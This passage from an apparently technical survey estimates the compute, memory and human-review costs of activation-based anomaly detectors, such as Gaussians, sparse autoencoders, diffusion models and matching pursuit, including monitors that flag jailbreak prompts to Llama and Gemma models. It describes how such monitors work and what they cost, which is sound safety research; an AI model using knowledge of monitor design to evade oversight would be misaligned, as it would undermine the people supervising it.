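| Diffusion likelihood | EnP | TP | P |
| Sparse autoencoder | Enpd | pd | pd |
| Matching pursuit | depends on how the atoms are learned | kpd | pd |

For the Gaussian, building the covariance matrix takes on the order of nd² operations, and inverting it takes d³. The detector doesn't have to store the activations, because it can add each one to running totals and then discard it. Training a neural network takes about three multiply-adds per parameter for each activation, one for the prediction and two for the gradients.

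An SAE does nearly all of its computation in the encoder, since the decoder only adds up k atoms. Matching pursuit is slower because it compares the remainder with all p atoms at each of its k steps. It can avoid most of this work by storing the inner products between all pairs of atoms, but this means keeping p² numbers in memory.

### An eight-billion-parameter model

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and activations with 4,096 coordinates. It uses each of its eight billion parameters roughly once per token, so processing a token takes about eight billion multiply-adds.

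The inverse covariance matrix for one layer has 4,096² entries, or about 17 million, which take up 67 MB at four bytes each. Computing one Mahalanobis distance takes one multiply-add per entry, or 0.2% of the model's computation for the token. An SAE with 65,536 latents has 268 million encoder weights, so encoding one activation adds 3.4% to the model's computation.

Scoring every layer multiplies these figures by 32, and the SAEs then require slightly more computation than Llama itself. At two bytes per weight, a common format for running language models, the 32 SAEs take up 34 GB and Llama takes up 16 GB. Scoring one activation per prompt instead of one per token divides the added computation by the number of tokens in the prompt. The next table gives the added computation for a 200-token prompt as a percentage of Llama's.

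| What the detector scores | Gaussian | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, one layer | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Every token, all layers | 6.7% | 107% |
| One activation per prompt, one layer | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| One activation per prompt, all layers | 0.03% | 0.5% |

An SAE-based detector gets this saving only if it reduces the prompt to one activation before encoding it. Shaheen and Mendelson's transition detector averages the codes instead, so it has to encode every token first. With 16,000 latents on each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, this encoding adds more than a third to the model's computation.

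Diffusion models need much more computation. Luo and colleagues' model for an eight-billion-parameter Llama has 3.4 billion parameters, so a single denoising step adds 43% to Llama's computation. Computing a likelihood with the 50 steps that Järve and colleagues used would take more than 20 times as much computation as running Llama, even before estimating the divergence. Matching pursuit with 65,536 atoms and 50 steps would take 1.7 times as much as Llama. Storing the inner products between atoms would bring this close to the computation of an SAE encoder, but they would take up 17 GB per layer.

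The memory and computation needed for neighbor search depend mostly on the size of the reference set. For the 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs, activations with 768 coordinates take up 3.9 GB, and comparing a new image with all of them takes about 6% as much computation as running ViT-B/16. The 1% sample that worked for Sun and colleagues would reduce the 3.9 GB to 39 MB. A reference set of one billion Llama activations would take up 16 TB, and searching it for a single token would take about 500 times as much computation as running Llama on that token. A detector for text therefore needs a much smaller sample or an index that skips most comparisons.

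### Measured costs of small detectors

Training a dictionary for an image classifier can take only minutes. Oh and colleagues trained their SAE with 7,680 latents on one RTX 4080, a consumer graphics card, and 100 passes over the ImageNet activations took about 17 minutes. That figure must exclude collecting the activations, because each pass took 10 seconds, which is far too short to run 1.28 million photographs through a vision transformer. Judging by parameter counts, running the photographs through ViT-B/16 once takes about five times as much computation as all 100 training passes.

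Shin and Kim trained the SAE for PLUS in 7 to 9 minutes on stored activations from Swin-T, using one RTX A5000 and at most 3.7 GiB of its memory. PLUS then has to store 32 to 126 MiB for 1,000 classes, depending on the network. Storing a full covariance matrix for every class would take 2.4 GB with 768 coordinates and 16.8 GB with 2,048. Computing the PLUS score took 0.4 to 0.7 microseconds per image, at most 0.2% of the classifier's running time, but the detector that PLUS supplements takes additional time.

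Karmacharya and colleagues say that training a separate SAE for each layer, as SAID does, is resource-intensive. That is a fair warning for large models, but their own SAEs are small. If each photograph contributes one activation per layer, training all four on the vision transformer should take less computation than training Oh and colleagues' single SAE. Karmacharya and colleagues also point out that SAID stores less than neighbor search. Its mean codes and encoders take about 58 MB, compared with 16 GB for the full reference set at four layers. A 1% sample of the reference set would take 157 MB, so SAID's advantage in practice is much smaller.

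For language models, the all-layer detector of Min and colleagues adds almost no computation. It scores one token per prompt, with about d multiply-adds per layer instead of d². On the two models where they measured speed, throughput stayed within 0.1% of the unmonitored model's. LLMScan, a supervised detector that intervenes on individual tokens and layers, needs 65 to 113 passes through the model for each prompt. Its average AUROC for detecting jailbreaks was 16 points higher on Llama 3 8B and 3 points higher on Qwen2.5 14B, but it also needs labeled examples of each attack.

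### Dictionaries for large language models

Training SAEs for language models takes far more computation and storage because every token yields an activation in every layer. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. They trained each one on 4 to 16 billion tokens and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. The project used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and, according to Google DeepMind (2024), about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B.

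Much of this resource use comes from training SAEs on every layer of two models. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, a training step on 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 latents. At that rate, training on eight billion tokens takes about one day. A detector that uses a single layer needs only one such SAE, and no SAE training if someone has already published a suitable one.

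Activations for eight billion tokens, taken from one position in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, take up about 100 TiB. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as computing them again. Storage therefore saves money for a team that trains several SAEs on the same activations, but not for a single run with settings fixed in advance. Luo and colleagues avoided storing the full set by keeping a small buffer, which they refilled from the language model while the diffusion model trained. Their longest run took 5.6 days on one A100, an Nvidia data-center GPU.

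A dictionary can be larger than the model it describes. Leask and colleagues point out that the largest SAEs for Gemma 2 2B have almost five billion parameters. Encoding one activation with such an SAE takes nearly as much computation as running Gemma on one token.

The successor to Gemma Scope covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. Google DeepMind's release announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than one trillion trained parameters. Some of the new dictionaries span several layers, and these are especially resource-intensive. Their decoder connects every pair of layers, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of layers (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, in the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2*). Code that exploits sparsity keeps the computation roughly proportional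 to the number of layers, but the weights still have to fit in memory, so the team split them across many chips.

Larger dictionaries also need more data. Gao and colleagues trained their SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. In their GPT-4 experiments, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew roughly as p^0.65, where p is the number of latents. They expect this trend to break eventually, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero. If the computation per token grows in proportion to p, a dictionary with ten times as many latents needs about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much computation.

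Even the 16-million-latent SAE lost a lot of information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% as much computation.

### What ITDA saves

ITDA takes its atoms directly from stored activations, which avoids most of the computation needed to train an SAE. On GPT-2 small, Leask and colleagues built each dictionary in 8 minutes on average, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. They also built dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on one consumer GPU, using a million activations that they had collected with separate software for accessing large models. Collecting enough activations to run a standard benchmark on these dictionaries was too expensive.

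The tradeoff is less accurate reconstruction, especially on Gemma 2. On Pythia models, ITDA was generally more accurate than SAEs with an L1 penalty but less accurate than top-k SAEs.

ITDA also moves computation from training to scoring, because it runs matching pursuit on every activation. With the 17,939-atom dictionary for Llama 70B, 50 steps of matching pursuit would add about 10% to the model's computation per token, while an SAE encoder of the same size would add 0.2%. Storing the inner products between atoms would remove most of this difference and take only 1.3 GB. This would be worthwhile for a busy service, which scores far more tokens than it trains on.

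### Refitting after a model update

Updating a network changes its activations, so the detector needs new statistics and a new threshold. For a Gaussian fitted to 200 prompts of 200 tokens each, computing them takes seconds on a data-center GPU. Finding the prompts can take longer, because they have to match the application and someone has to check that they are normal.

Leask and colleagues think training new SAEs for every fine-tuned version of a model takes too many resources. However, an existing SAE often remains usable after fine-tuning. Luo and colleagues took a diffusion model and an SAE, both trained on a base Llama model, and applied them to the chat version. The reconstructions raised the chat model's prediction loss by 0.22 for the SAE and 0.09 for the diffusion model, only slightly more than the increases of 0.20 and 0.05 on the base model. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned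 their base-model SAEs on conversations. This converged faster than training new ones, and the latents remained comparable with the originals, so existing concept labels may still apply.

Old anomaly scores can fail even when reconstructions are good, as EleutherAI's flow density did on a fine-tuned model. A Mahalanobis distance on the same flow's outputs did much better, so after a model update it makes sense to keep the dictionary or flow, which takes a lot of compute to train, and refit only the statistics on top of it, which take little.

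### Reviewing the alarms

Human review can cost much more than computing. Suppose a service receives one million 200-token prompts a day, its detector flags 1% of them, and a reviewer needs one minute per alarm. Reviewing the 10,000 alarms takes 167 hours, a day's work for about 21 people. Encoding every token with a 65,536-latent SAE at one layer of Llama takes about 17 minutes on one A100 running at a third of its peak speed, and encoding them at all 32 layers takes about nine hours.

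A more expensive detector can pay for itself by slightly reducing false alarms. Flagging 0.9% of prompts instead of 1% would save almost 17 hours of review a day, which is worth more than nine hours of GPU time.

At a false-alarm rate of 12%, the lowest that Min and colleagues measured, the service would need about 250 reviewers. They propose returning a standard safe reply to every flagged prompt instead, which removes the need for reviewers but leaves some users' harmless requests unanswered.

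Concept labels might make each review faster. If they saved 10 seconds per alarm, reviewers would together save 28 hours a day in this example. Karmacharya and colleagues didn't test whether their labels speed up reviews.
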